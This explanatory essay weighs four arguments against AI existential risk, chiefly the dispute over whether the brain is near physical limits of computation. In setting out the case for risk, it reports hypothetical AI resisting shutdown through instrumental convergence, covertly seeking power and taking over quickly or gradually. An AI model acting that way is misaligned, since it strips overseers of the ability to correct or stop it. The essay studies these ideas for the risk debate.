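# Arguments that advanced AI is not a serious risk: brain efficiency, non-computable minds, gradual economic change and distant timelines

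## What the four arguments are meant to disprove

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that AI could kill everyone, or leave people alive with no real say over their future. In May 2023, many of the best-known names in the field signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others in the field think the worry is baseless. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who puts it at effectively zero.

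People who dismiss the danger from advanced AI often give one of four reasons. Some hold that the human brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows, so machines cannot greatly outperform it (the efficiency argument). Some hold that real understanding requires something no computer can do (the non-computability argument). Others expect economic forces to spread the change over decades (the gradual-change argument), or think dangerous AI is too far off to matter now (the distance argument). All four are replies to a particular case for worry, and they are hard to judge without knowing that case.

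### The case for serious risk

Stripped down, the case is a chain with three links:

1. AI becomes far more capable than people.
2. It pursues aims that people did not intend, or it serves a few people against the rest.
3. Nobody manages to correct it in time.

Papers divide the chain of argument into different numbers of steps. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) uses three steps, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), uses five. The papers also differ a little on what counts as the catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues mean extinction, while Cappelen and colleagues also include near-extinction and a world in which people can no longer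 make meaningful choices.

The premise about capability could hold without a single superintelligent machine. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AI systems no smarter than a person might be enough, if they were in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual explanation of why a capable system might do harm, which has two parts. First, people find it hard to specify what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he could not eat. Second, whatever final goal a system has, it will be helped by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping that goal unchanged. This is called instrumental convergence. On this account, a system could resist a shutdown without malice, simply because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Grace adds that a bad goal may look like a good one for a while.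 An AI with the sole aim of maximising a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue at everyone's expense.

People can cause harm by misusing AI even if the AI does what they want. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Misuse can also take forms other than terrorism. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a research group called AI Impacts, includes the possibility that AI gives some group the power to bring about a future that it prefers but most other people would regard as a disaster.

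People routinely correct faulty technology, so the last link in the argument needs a reason they would fail to correct AI. One reason is that a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could anticipate their countermeasures. Grace allows that superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, or might accumulate money and influence over years until it controlled the future. AI Impacts also describes ways people could lose control without any contest. They might hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, or events might move too fast for people to make considered choices.

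Grace wrote out this case in order to list the gaps in it, and several of them are in the step about the AI's aims. An AI might make clever plans to keep Walmart profitable without any tendency to seize the world for that purpose. People's values also differ already, so a future run by an AI with slightly wrong values might be no worse than one run by somebody else. Oddly, the four arguments all dispute AI's capability or its timing rather than this weak step.

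### How fast and how far

Much of the disagreement about time involves two terms, "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up. The mathematician Irving John Good introduced the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would become better at improving it further. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast (or "hard") takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow (or "soft") one lasts years to decades. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares a slow takeoff to global warming of a few degrees over a century, and a fast one to warming of 100 degrees in a week.

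"Explosion" refers to a mechanism, while "takeoff" refers to how long the change takes. A self-improvement loop could run slowly if every round needed new factories and years of experiments. A takeoff could also be fast without a loop if one discovery greatly increased AI's abilities. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title as Yampolskiy's earlier paper, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) suggest that a slow takeoff might take ten or twenty years, which is not long to rewrite laws and retrain a workforce.

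People in this debate usually measure gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a gap of six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. A quantity that doubles every year grows by one order of magnitude in a little over three years and by six in about twenty. If the doubling time shrank to a month, growing by six would take about twenty months. This is why people who argue about takeoff care so much about whether AI can speed up AI research.

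In December 2026, the best AI systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks proofs step by step, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Methods for aligning AI systems with their makers' intentions and for monitoring what they do are still imperfect.

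### Where each argument breaks the chain

The four arguments break the chain in different places:

- The efficiency argument denies great capability. If the brain is near a physical limit, then there is little room above it.
- The non-computability argument also denies great capability, on the ground that no program can have what human understanding has.
- The gradual-change argument denies suddenness. AI may become very capable, but people will have years in which to notice trouble and fix it.
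- The distance argument denies urgency. The whole chain might hold one day, and there would still be no reason to work on it now.

Not everyone who defends one of these premises concludes that AI is safe. A physicist can think the brain is remarkably efficient and still worry about AI, and an economist who expects a slow transition may still expect it to go badly. So it makes sense to ask separately whether each premise is true, whether safety follows if it is true, and whether it rules out every kind of harm or only one.

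Suppose someone says that a lorry is no danger to the children of a village because a limiter keeps it under 90 kilometres an hour. The premise is false if the limiter is broken. Even if it works, the lorry is still dangerous, because the limit is too high and a lorry at 80 can kill a child. And even a limiter set to walking pace would not stop a load from sliding off the back.

Yampolskiy applies the same reasoning to the claim that fundamental limits on computation rule out an intelligence explosion. He notes that such limits are not reassuring if they lie above human ability. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how far above human ability the limits lie, which matters a lot to how bad things could get.

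### The wider family of objections

The four arguments are among many objections to AI risk. Yampolskiy's 2021 paper sorts such objections into six categories: priorities, technical matters, AI safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. "Too far" and "soft takeoff" appear under priorities, since they are reasons to do something else first. Claims that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or self-improvement is impossible appear under technical matters.

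Two years later Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collected many more objections from interviews, magazine articles, blog posts and papers, and answered each one. They distinguish denial, which rejects the dangers outright, from scepticism, which accepts some risk but doubts its extent. They sort the objections by type of mistaken thinking into nine named groups, with headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", and a miscellany. They therefore label objections as mistakes before showing that they are wrong, and many of the rebuttals are only a sentence or two long. Yampolskiy also gave the 99% estimate. The survey is very useful as a catalogue of what sceptics have said, but much less useful for judging whether they are wrong.

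The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts objections by which part of the case for risk they reject, without taking a side. "Fizzlers" think superintelligence is not coming. "How-skeptics" think it could not take over, and "why-skeptics" think it would not want to. "Solvabilists" expect people to solve the problem in time, and "anthropociders" would welcome the replacement of humanity. Three claims count as fizzling: that biological intelligence relies on quantum effects computers cannot replicate, that intelligence has a ceiling near human level, and that superintelligence is very far away. The gradual-change argument does not clearly fit any category. It is closest to the how-skeptics' hope that many AIs will arrive at around the same time and keep working within the existing economy and its laws. The post also notes that weaker versions of these positions can add up.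 For example, someone who thinks AI is fairly distant and the safety problem fairly easy may have good reason not to worry, even if neither belief would be enough alone.

Many objections to AI risk fall outside these four. Swoboda and colleagues examine the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and biased algorithms. They find no evidence for one of its premises, that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. Even if the complaint were sound, the risk could be just as large, because the complaint is about where attention should go. The investor Marc Andreessen attacks the step in the risk argument that concerns an AI's aims. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning, the argument contradicts itself because it requires an AI capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a code bug or blind rule-following makes it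 go wrong. This would be a contradiction if being good at a task guaranteed choosing the right task, which believers in the risk deny.

A survey by Field gives some idea of how common these views are among people who work on AI. Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 of them, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and received 111 replies. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Another 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.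 Since 42% and 77% add up to 119%, roughly a fifth of respondents, at least, must have agreed both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned. The percentages are rough because only one in ten people replied, and they predate the results of 2026.

Cappelen and colleagues turn the whole exercise round and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main "survival stories". Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). Failing those, powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy people (alignment), or people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason (oversight). The stories work like stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which disaster has to find a hole in every slice. The chance of disaster is therefore the product of the chances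 that each layer fails, given that the layers before it have failed:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. That chance falls to 0.01% if each layer has a 90% chance of working, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. These inputs are only illustrative. Safety is also harder to secure over the framework's time frame of a few thousand years than over a few decades, and a sceptic may fairly refuse the burden of proof that the framework places on them.

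A single argument can still lower the estimate considerably. Someone who gives the last three layers even odds, and whom the efficiency or non-computability argument has made 90% confident of a technical plateau, arrives at a 1.25% chance that AI destroys humanity. That is a fifth of the 6.25% that even odds throughout would give, but still well above zero. The plateau also has to be low. Cappelen and colleagues define it as one where AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, either by going rogue or in the hands of terrorists, and a limit on brilliance alone might not ensure that. Gradual change and distant timelines are not among the survival stories, since both allow extremely powerful AI to arrive eventually. They can help only by giving people longer to agree on a ban, get alignment right or build oversight that works, and only if people use the time.

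## The claim that the human brain is near the physical limit of computation

The efficiency argument compares the energy a brain uses with the minimum energy needed to do the same computation. Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in neural networks and graphics chips, made this comparison in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he used it to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy, while Cannell estimates that it uses about ten times the minimum. If he is right, a computer as efficient as the brain would have little room left to improve its efficiency, at least if it were the kind of computer people now build.

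### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces some heat. When a computer resets a memory cell to zero, it loses any record of whether the cell held a 0 or a 1. Physics conserves information, so the lost bit has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms. The least heat this can release is

E = kT ln 2

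Here E is the energy, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts a temperature into an energy. The factor ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), appears because a bit has two possible states. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the formula gives 0.018 electronvolts (usually rounded to 0.02), or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. At body temperature, the result is only about 3% higher.

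*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply to Cannell by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, gives the example of a machine that adds two 8-bit numbers, keeps the sum and discards the originals. The machine has erased about 8 bits, so it must release at least 0.14 electronvolts of heat.

This minimum energy applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run its steps backwards, could in principle release almost no heat. Ordinary chips and brains are irreversible because they constantly erase information. Cannell means his limits to apply only to irreversible machines, and he conceded in the comments on DaemonicSigil's post that he had sometimes forgotten to say so.

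### From one bit to a whole brain

No useful switch can operate at Landauer's minimum energy. A switch holds its state behind an energy barrier, and heat constantly disturbs it. The chance that this flips the switch is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. With a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts, the switch is wrong nearly half the time and therefore useless. At 0.1 electronvolts it errs once in every 50 to 100 operations, which error correction could make tolerable. At 1 electronvolt errors are extremely rare. Cannell puts them at one in 10²⁵, but the formula gives about one in 10¹⁷, and reaching 10²⁵ takes about 1.5 electronvolts. This mistake hardly matters because the argument is about factors of ten. He concludes that practical computing takes between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt per bit, or 5 to 50 times Landauer's minimum. This assumes that the whole barrier energy turns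 to heat each time, which DaemonicSigil disputes.

Cannell estimates the energy lost in wires using a model from the engineers Ralph Cavin, Paolo Lugli and Victor Zhirnov. It treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron carrying 1 electronvolt and roughly the size of a molecule. Cannell assumes that each tile uses one full bit energy to pass the bit to its neighbour. A wire then loses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit for every nanometre, or 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per millimetre. With weaker signals and heavy error correction, the loss falls to about 10 femtojoules per millimetre. Real wires on chips fall in much the same range, and one design he cites uses 40. He was impressed by how often this simple model roughly predicted measurements he had not yet looked up.

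For the brain he starts from a total length of about 10⁹ metres of nerve fibre. That is a million kilometres, more than twice the distance to the Moon, but it is a reasonable figure. AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* cites a 1998 estimate, from work on rodents, that an average neuron in the cortex has 10 to 40 millimetres of outgoing fibre (the axon) and 4 millimetres of incoming fibre (the dendrites). If the 16 billion or so neurons of the human cortex were like that, they alone would have between 220,000 and 700,000 kilometres. Cannell takes the average traffic on each fibre to be 10 bits a second, so the power comes to

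10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre = 1 watt

With weaker, less reliable signals it would be 0.1 watts. He reports that estimates of the wiring's actual use are within about a factor of ten of this. One estimate, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, is only twice the Landauer limit for each nanometre of axon.

The third part of the calculation concerns synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. An incoming spike produces a response whose size depends on the strength of the synapse, so the synapse in effect multiplies the signal by a stored number. Artificial neural networks spend most of their time on the same operation. A digital chip multiplies using a large array of on-off switches, whereas the synapse's method is analog. It lets charged particles through a membrane, and the number that pass through represents the result.

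If each particle crosses partly at random, the total varies by about the square root of the number of particles, so N particles can represent only about √N different levels. To distinguish the 256 levels of 8-bit precision, a synapse needs about 256², or 65,536, particles. Each extra bit of precision quadruples that number. Cannell rounds up to 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, so one multiplication takes around 10,000 electronvolts. The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which fire on average once every two seconds. That makes 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, or up to 10¹⁵ if each firing counts as several operations, so the minimum power is between 0.1 and 1 watt, or a little more.

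The result depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits. At 5 bits, which is about what researchers have measured in one part of the brain, the same formula requires only 1,000 particles. Cannell replies that synapses vary in size, and that the few precise ones use most of the energy because each additional bit takes four times as much energy as the last. He also points out that artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection while they are learning. His figure of 100,000 particles is close to the number of ions that cross the membrane when a typical synapse fires, which he had not used as an input.

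Wiring and synapses together therefore need roughly 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell says the brain uses 10 watts, and other writers usually say 20. So the brain uses between 5 and 100 times his minimum, depending on which figures one uses. He describes the brain as "within an order of magnitude or so" of the minimum, which is towards the end of that range that favors his claim.

He reaches a similar answer by looking at the graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. He estimates that a GPU from 2021 moves a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switches and uses about 100 times the power of an ideal chip that moved only one. Even the ideal chip would need wiring, and including it reduces the gap to about ten times. A GPU draws about 300 watts and performs about as many operations a second as he attributes to the brain. He reasons that if the GPU is within one or two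 orders of magnitude of its limit, and the brain does comparable work on a thirtieth of the power, the brain must be close to the limit too.

Cannell thinks that the brain's radius is probably about ten times larger than it strictly needs to be. Shrinking it by that much would shorten the wires, but the synapses would give off as much heat as before through a hundredth of the surface. The brain already sheds about 1,000 watts per square metre, as much as strong sunlight delivers. There may also be little room to shrink the parts, since Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human axons may already be at or close to their physical limit.

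### Why a slow brain can be an efficient one

Speed seems to be the brain's obvious weakness. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve signals travel at 100 metres a second. Computer chips run at about a billion cycles a second, and their signals travel at around half the speed of light. The brain is roughly a million times slower on both measures.

Cannell argues that this is a sensible use of a small energy budget. A circuit's power use rises in proportion to how often it switches. A machine with the brain's design and efficiency would use 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second, 10 kilowatts at a million, and 10 megawatts at a billion, which would make an object the size of a head hotter than the surface of the Sun.

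With only 10 watts of power, a designer can therefore have a huge memory that runs slowly or a small one that runs fast. Cannell thinks the huge memory is more useful to anything that has to learn about the world. By his estimate, a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits of compressed experience in a lifetime, which is about as much as the brain's synapses can store, and he doubts that this is a coincidence.

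GPUs have the opposite balance of arithmetic and memory. A single GPU can do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but in 2021 it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold one. Running such a network would take about a thousand GPUs, which together could do enough arithmetic to run a thousand copies at once.

Most of the extra energy would go on moving data. A GPU stores connection strengths in memory a few centimetres from the circuits that use them. Fetching a brain's worth of them once would take about 3,000 joules by Cannell's figures, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. In a brain, each synapse stores its own strength and does its own multiplying. Only the outputs of neurons have to travel any distance, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of those. Cannell expects AI hardware to move towards neuromorphic chips, which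 copy this arrangement.

The brain also needs few steps to complete a task. A person can recognise an object in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes between a dozen and a hundred steps. Cannell infers that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware at the same clock speed. That artificial brain could still be far faster than a human brain, given enough power. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he accepts that AI systems with enormous resources can run much faster than people.

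### The estimate Cannell was answering

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a machine could be much more efficient than a brain. He compared the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel. ATP synthase may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to perfect it, and brains are much newer. A neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of its fibres to be ready to fire again, and Yudkowsky concluded that the brain's computation is "something like half a million times less efficient" than the physical limit for its temperature. He thought the brain's software was worse than its hardware would suggest, because general intelligence evolved more recently than neurons did.

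The number is a side point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where Yudkowsky mostly argues against forecasting the arrival of AI from estimates of how much computation a brain does. He compares this to noticing that a brain runs on 20 watts and predicting human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks brains and machines use resources so differently that the comparison is nearly useless for setting dates.

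Cannell still took the number seriously and checked it in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each operation uses about 600,000 electronvolts. Improving efficiency by six orders of magnitude would leave less than 1 electronvolt per operation, which by his estimate is about enough to flip one switch reliably. But in each operation the synapse has to read a stored value, multiply by it and update it.

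Cannell sees two ways to read Yudkowsky's claim. The first is that somebody could build an irreversible machine as clever as a brain that uses a millionth of the energy, without being much larger or slower. Cannell thinks this is false. The second is that the brain is a million times less efficient than an ideal reversible computer. He accepts this but doubts that such a computer would be useful, because it would probably have to be huge, very sensitive to errors, or made of exotic materials. He is fairly sure that Yudkowsky meant the first, because Yudkowsky's complaint about pumping ions would be odd in a comparison with a superconducting or optical machine.

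Some experts partly agree with this view. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, said that because the brain uses so much energy, we should presume that evolution has strongly optimised it for efficiency. He also said that physicists in his field mostly regard reversible computing as a non-starter. However, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain comes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

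### From efficient brains to a slower takeoff

The brain's efficiency matters to AI risk because it affects how much hardware could still improve once AI matched the brain. If brains were six orders of magnitude below the practical limit, Cannell would expect chips to improve by about that much after reaching parity. This would take around twenty years at the pace of recent decades, but an intelligence explosion might make it happen much faster. If brains are already near the limit, chips that match them are too, and most of the improvement is over before the explosion can start.

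*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* has a more general version, in which three factors cap how intelligent a system can be:

intelligence = (intelligence per operation) × (operations per joule) × (joules)

A second formula uses dollars instead of joules, and the lower of the two results is the limit. For an AI to become a million times more capable in a few days, these factors together would have to grow by a factor of a million. If the brain is near the physical limit of efficiency, operations per joule probably cannot grow much, so the AI would have to acquire far more energy and chips or find far better software.

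Cannell first considers chips, since new ones take months or years to make. In 2023 he put the world's stock of top GPUs at under a million, each able to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an AI that seized them all could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. From the amount of computing a brain does in its first thirty years or so, he estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and he supposes that each level above human needs ten times more than the one before. A week on all those GPUs would not quite be enough to advance one level at the high end of his range, but would be enough for perhaps three at the low end. Three levels in a week would be a fast takeoff, so the conclusion depends heavily on which end is right. It also depends on the number of chips, and Cannell expected later growth in hardware to change the calculation.

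Yudkowsky's answer to the shortage of chips is that the AI would build molecular machines and use them to make its own hardware. Cannell calls this a forlorn hope. He argues that living cells are already molecular machines, and that they copy DNA and move matter using close to the minimum energy. In his view, the most workable nanotechnology would resemble biology, so an AI that used it to make computers would end up with something like a million brains in vats, which would need years to learn anything.

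The remaining factor is software, which Cannell explicitly left out of *Brain Efficiency*. He argues that there is probably no radically better design left to find, because evolution arrived at similar neural circuits in several separate lineages and human engineers then arrived at them again. He adds that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed about 40,000 games of Go to match human champions, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. He does expect some gains, and says he has found room for perhaps a few orders of magnitude "here or there", though he thinks AI will need much of that just to reach human level. In the discussion under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he fairly describes this part of his case as "softer and less quantitative" than the part about hardware. The claim that no AI will undergo an overnight intelligence explosion on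 existing machines needs both parts, and only the hardware part is based on physics.

### Cannell's own view of the danger

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell calls AI obviously dangerous "for we are dangerous". He argues against one particular scenario, in which an AI rewrites its own code, becomes vastly superhuman within days and kills everyone with nanotechnology. In the follow-up, he rates even that scenario as "possible but unlikely". He would take it more seriously if brain-level performance turned out to need computing power at the low end of his range, or if somebody found a good way to train one AI on chips scattered around the world.

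Cannell expects a slower transition, but his outlook is not much more cheerful. He expects AI systems in data centres to take most of the well-paid intellectual work. Human bodies would stay useful for a long time as cheap and efficient general-purpose robots, so even a hostile AI would have reason to keep people around, and would seek power covertly. If AI does cause human extinction, Cannell thinks it will probably do so by gradually outcompeting people in the economy. He tells his readers that they will probably die when they can no longer afford the technology that would keep them alive. In the same discussion under DaemonicSigil's post, he describes progress as mostly smooth but "crazy transformative", and expects it to lead to a singularity (a point where change becomes too fast to follow) in about 2048.

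The limited reassurance he offers rests partly on a different argument. Developers train AI on human writing, so he expects it to inherit human habits of thought, including their quirks. He thinks this undermines Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's aims will be alien by default, but he does not say that its aims will be good. In *Brain Efficiency*, he advises anyone who wants benevolent AI to drop everything and learn how brains work.

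People who cite Cannell's physics to dismiss all risk from AI therefore go further than he does. Stiefel and Coggan make a stronger claim about energy in *Energetics of artificial intelligence*. They argue that superintelligence will never emerge on present-day semiconductor technology, because it would need far more energy than brains do and would have to outdo a large population of people, not just one. Cannell's figures suggest otherwise. He wrote in 2022 that if engineers knew how the brain works, they could train a thousand brain-sized agents on about a thousand GPUs in roughly a month, for about $1 million, and run them on a kilowatt each or less. He thought the world could support billions of them without a dramatic increase in power production. That looks optimistic, since at a kilowatt each a billion would draw a terawatt, or nearly a third of the electricity the world generates.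 But ten million would need only 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large power stations produce, and Cappelen and colleagues thought that millions of AI systems no smarter than a person might be enough for a catastrophe.

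## How far the brain is from physical limits

Cannell's claim concerns the ratio of the power a brain uses to the least power that could do the same work. Everyone in the dispute accepts that a brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. They disagree about the least power, and published figures for it range from about 2 watts down to a few hundred-thousandths of a watt.

### Three objections to Cannell's figure

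In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil disputes the three main parts of Cannell's calculation: the energy per bit, the energy per multiplication and the energy needed to move data.

Cannell estimates that each bit dissipates 5 to 50 times Landauer's minimum, because a switch needs a tall energy barrier to hold its state against thermal noise. DaemonicSigil agrees that the barrier is necessary but denies that its energy has to turn to heat. A machine can lower the barrier gradually, push the bit to zero and raise the barrier again, recovering most of the energy, much as an electric car does when it brakes. Only 0.02 electronvolts has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. One of Cannell's sources for his error formula was a paper by Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing. Frank assumes in one section that the machine loses all the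 energy, then explains in the next that it could recover part of it.

Cannell replied that all of that energy does turn to heat in any conventional computer and in any brain, and that several other engineers he had cited agree. He added that a machine reaches Landauer's minimum only if it erases infinitely slowly or makes too many errors to be useful. DaemonicSigil accepts a figure of about 1 electronvolt for present technology. So the factor of up to 50 applies to the switches people now build, but thermodynamics does not require it. Slowness is also a weak objection, because a brain takes about 10 milliseconds over each step, which is a very long time for a switch a few nanometres across.

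The gap is much wider for multiplication. Cannell's formula gives roughly 6,000 electronvolts for one 8-bit multiplication in a synapse, which he rounds up to 10,000. DaemonicSigil replies that physics doesn't require a machine to multiply by counting charged particles. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases 16 bits, which takes at least 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts. If the brain uses the randomness of its synapses, absorbing random bits from the surroundings gives energy back.

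Cannell called this nonsense because it leaves out the multiplier's design and wiring. His objection is reasonable for ordinary circuits, since the figure of 0.32 electronvolts holds only if the multiplier erases nothing while computing its answer, which requires a reversible circuit. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has roughly two thousand transistors, so at 1 electronvolt each, plus wiring, it uses thousands of electronvolts. His figure of 6,000 is therefore a fair estimate for a conventional machine, but about 20,000 times too high as a physical limit.

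There is no minimum amount of energy needed to move a bit. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy used to launch it can be recovered by slowing it down at the far end. Cannell had already acknowledged that light and superconducting wires can carry signals almost without loss. He dismissed light because its wavelength is about a thousand times too long for the short connections on a chip, and superconductors as impractical. DaemonicSigil answered that some superconductors work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so a designer willing to cool the machine could already use them. A commenter mentioned research at Berkeley on optical links that would use about 6,000 electronvolts per bit from end to end. By Cannell's own figures, such links would use less energy than any wire longer than 6 to 60 micrometres.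 Cannell guessed that they might replace half the wiring, and so reduce energy use by a factor of two rather than ten.

DaemonicSigil's broader complaint is that Cannell presents judgements about engineering as if they were as certain as thermodynamics. Physicists expect the second law of thermodynamics to outlast almost any other theory, but nobody is that confident in a forecast about superconductors. Cannell admitted that his wording was loose, but he denied that his case against Yudkowsky needed a limit on every possible machine. He compared himself to someone checking whether a planned nuclear test will set fire to the atmosphere, who does not have to prove that no future technology could.

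He also strengthened his argument that conventional machines cannot close a gap of six orders of magnitude. Wiring accounts for about 90% of the energy, so even wiring that used no energy would cut the total only tenfold. The rest of the reduction would have to come from fully reversible logic.

### The prize for checking the physics

Later in 2023, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* offered money for entries that took the technical argument deeper, whichever side they supported. The organiser admired Cannell's analysis but could not judge it. At the time, the organiser thought DaemonicSigil had retreated to the weak claim that exotic machines might do better, but the entries that most damaged Cannell's analysis were about ordinary wires.

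The physicist Steven Byrnes rejected Cannell's picture of a wire as a row of tiles, each spending energy to copy the bit to the next. He gave the example of a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal crosses the wire much faster than that, so the voltage rises along the whole length together. No part of the wire holds a different bit from its neighbour, so no bits need to be copied or erased along the way.

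Ege Erdil, another entrant, suggested looking for a real cable that broke Cannell's limit, and a commenter called spxtr found one. The commenter's example was a 1-watt signal sent at 5 gigahertz through 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. By the manufacturer's figures, about 0.9 watts would turn to heat. With the remaining power, the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives a maximum of 160 billion bits a second. The heat loss is then about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower limit of 10 femtojoules.

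The calculation assumes an ideal receiver and a cable far too thick to fit on a chip. But Cannell's limit depends only on length, so it should apply to a thick cable too. This objection is stronger than DaemonicSigil's because coaxial cable is entirely conventional and irreversible. Chip wires do lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre, which spxtr attributes to engineering constraints. An axon fits the tile model better than a metal wire does, since it rebuilds its signal as it goes, but that doesn't show how much energy a replacement for axons would have to use.

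*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) announced prizes of $150 each for Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, was now "much more skeptical" of them and thought the tile model was probably invalid. The prize is weaker evidence than the cable because the organiser was a layman and the contest was not meant to decide who was right.

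### Whether reversible computing is possible in practice

Cannell's narrower claim matters most if conventional machines are the only kind anyone can build. One alternative is a reversible computer, which copies out its answer and then runs every step backwards until its working memory is blank again. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, concludes that such a machine would always use some energy because of memory resetting and other practical limits.

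Physicists disagree about how much the resetting matters. David Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that it cancels the energy savings, because reusing the machine requires erasing the old input and all the intermediate results. Jess Riedel, also speaking to Open Philanthropy, was sceptical of this objection because most interesting computations use far more memory in the middle than at the start or end. A known method can clear that extra memory reversibly, though it makes the computation two or three times slower.

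Riedel's argument seems stronger for something like a brain. Cannell's figure of 10¹⁵ bits for a lifetime's compressed experience is about 400,000 bits a second. Erasing those would take almost no energy compared with 10¹⁵ operations a second. Raw sensory input is larger, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

Wolpert is right that blanking memory takes energy, even if this happens outside the machine that uses it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proves that a machine supplied with blank memory can fill it with information about its surroundings while releasing arbitrarily little heat. If the machine has to reuse the same memory, Landauer's minimum applies to every bit it learns. A reversible brain could therefore use less energy to think, but it would still need at least Landauer's minimum to erase what it had stored.

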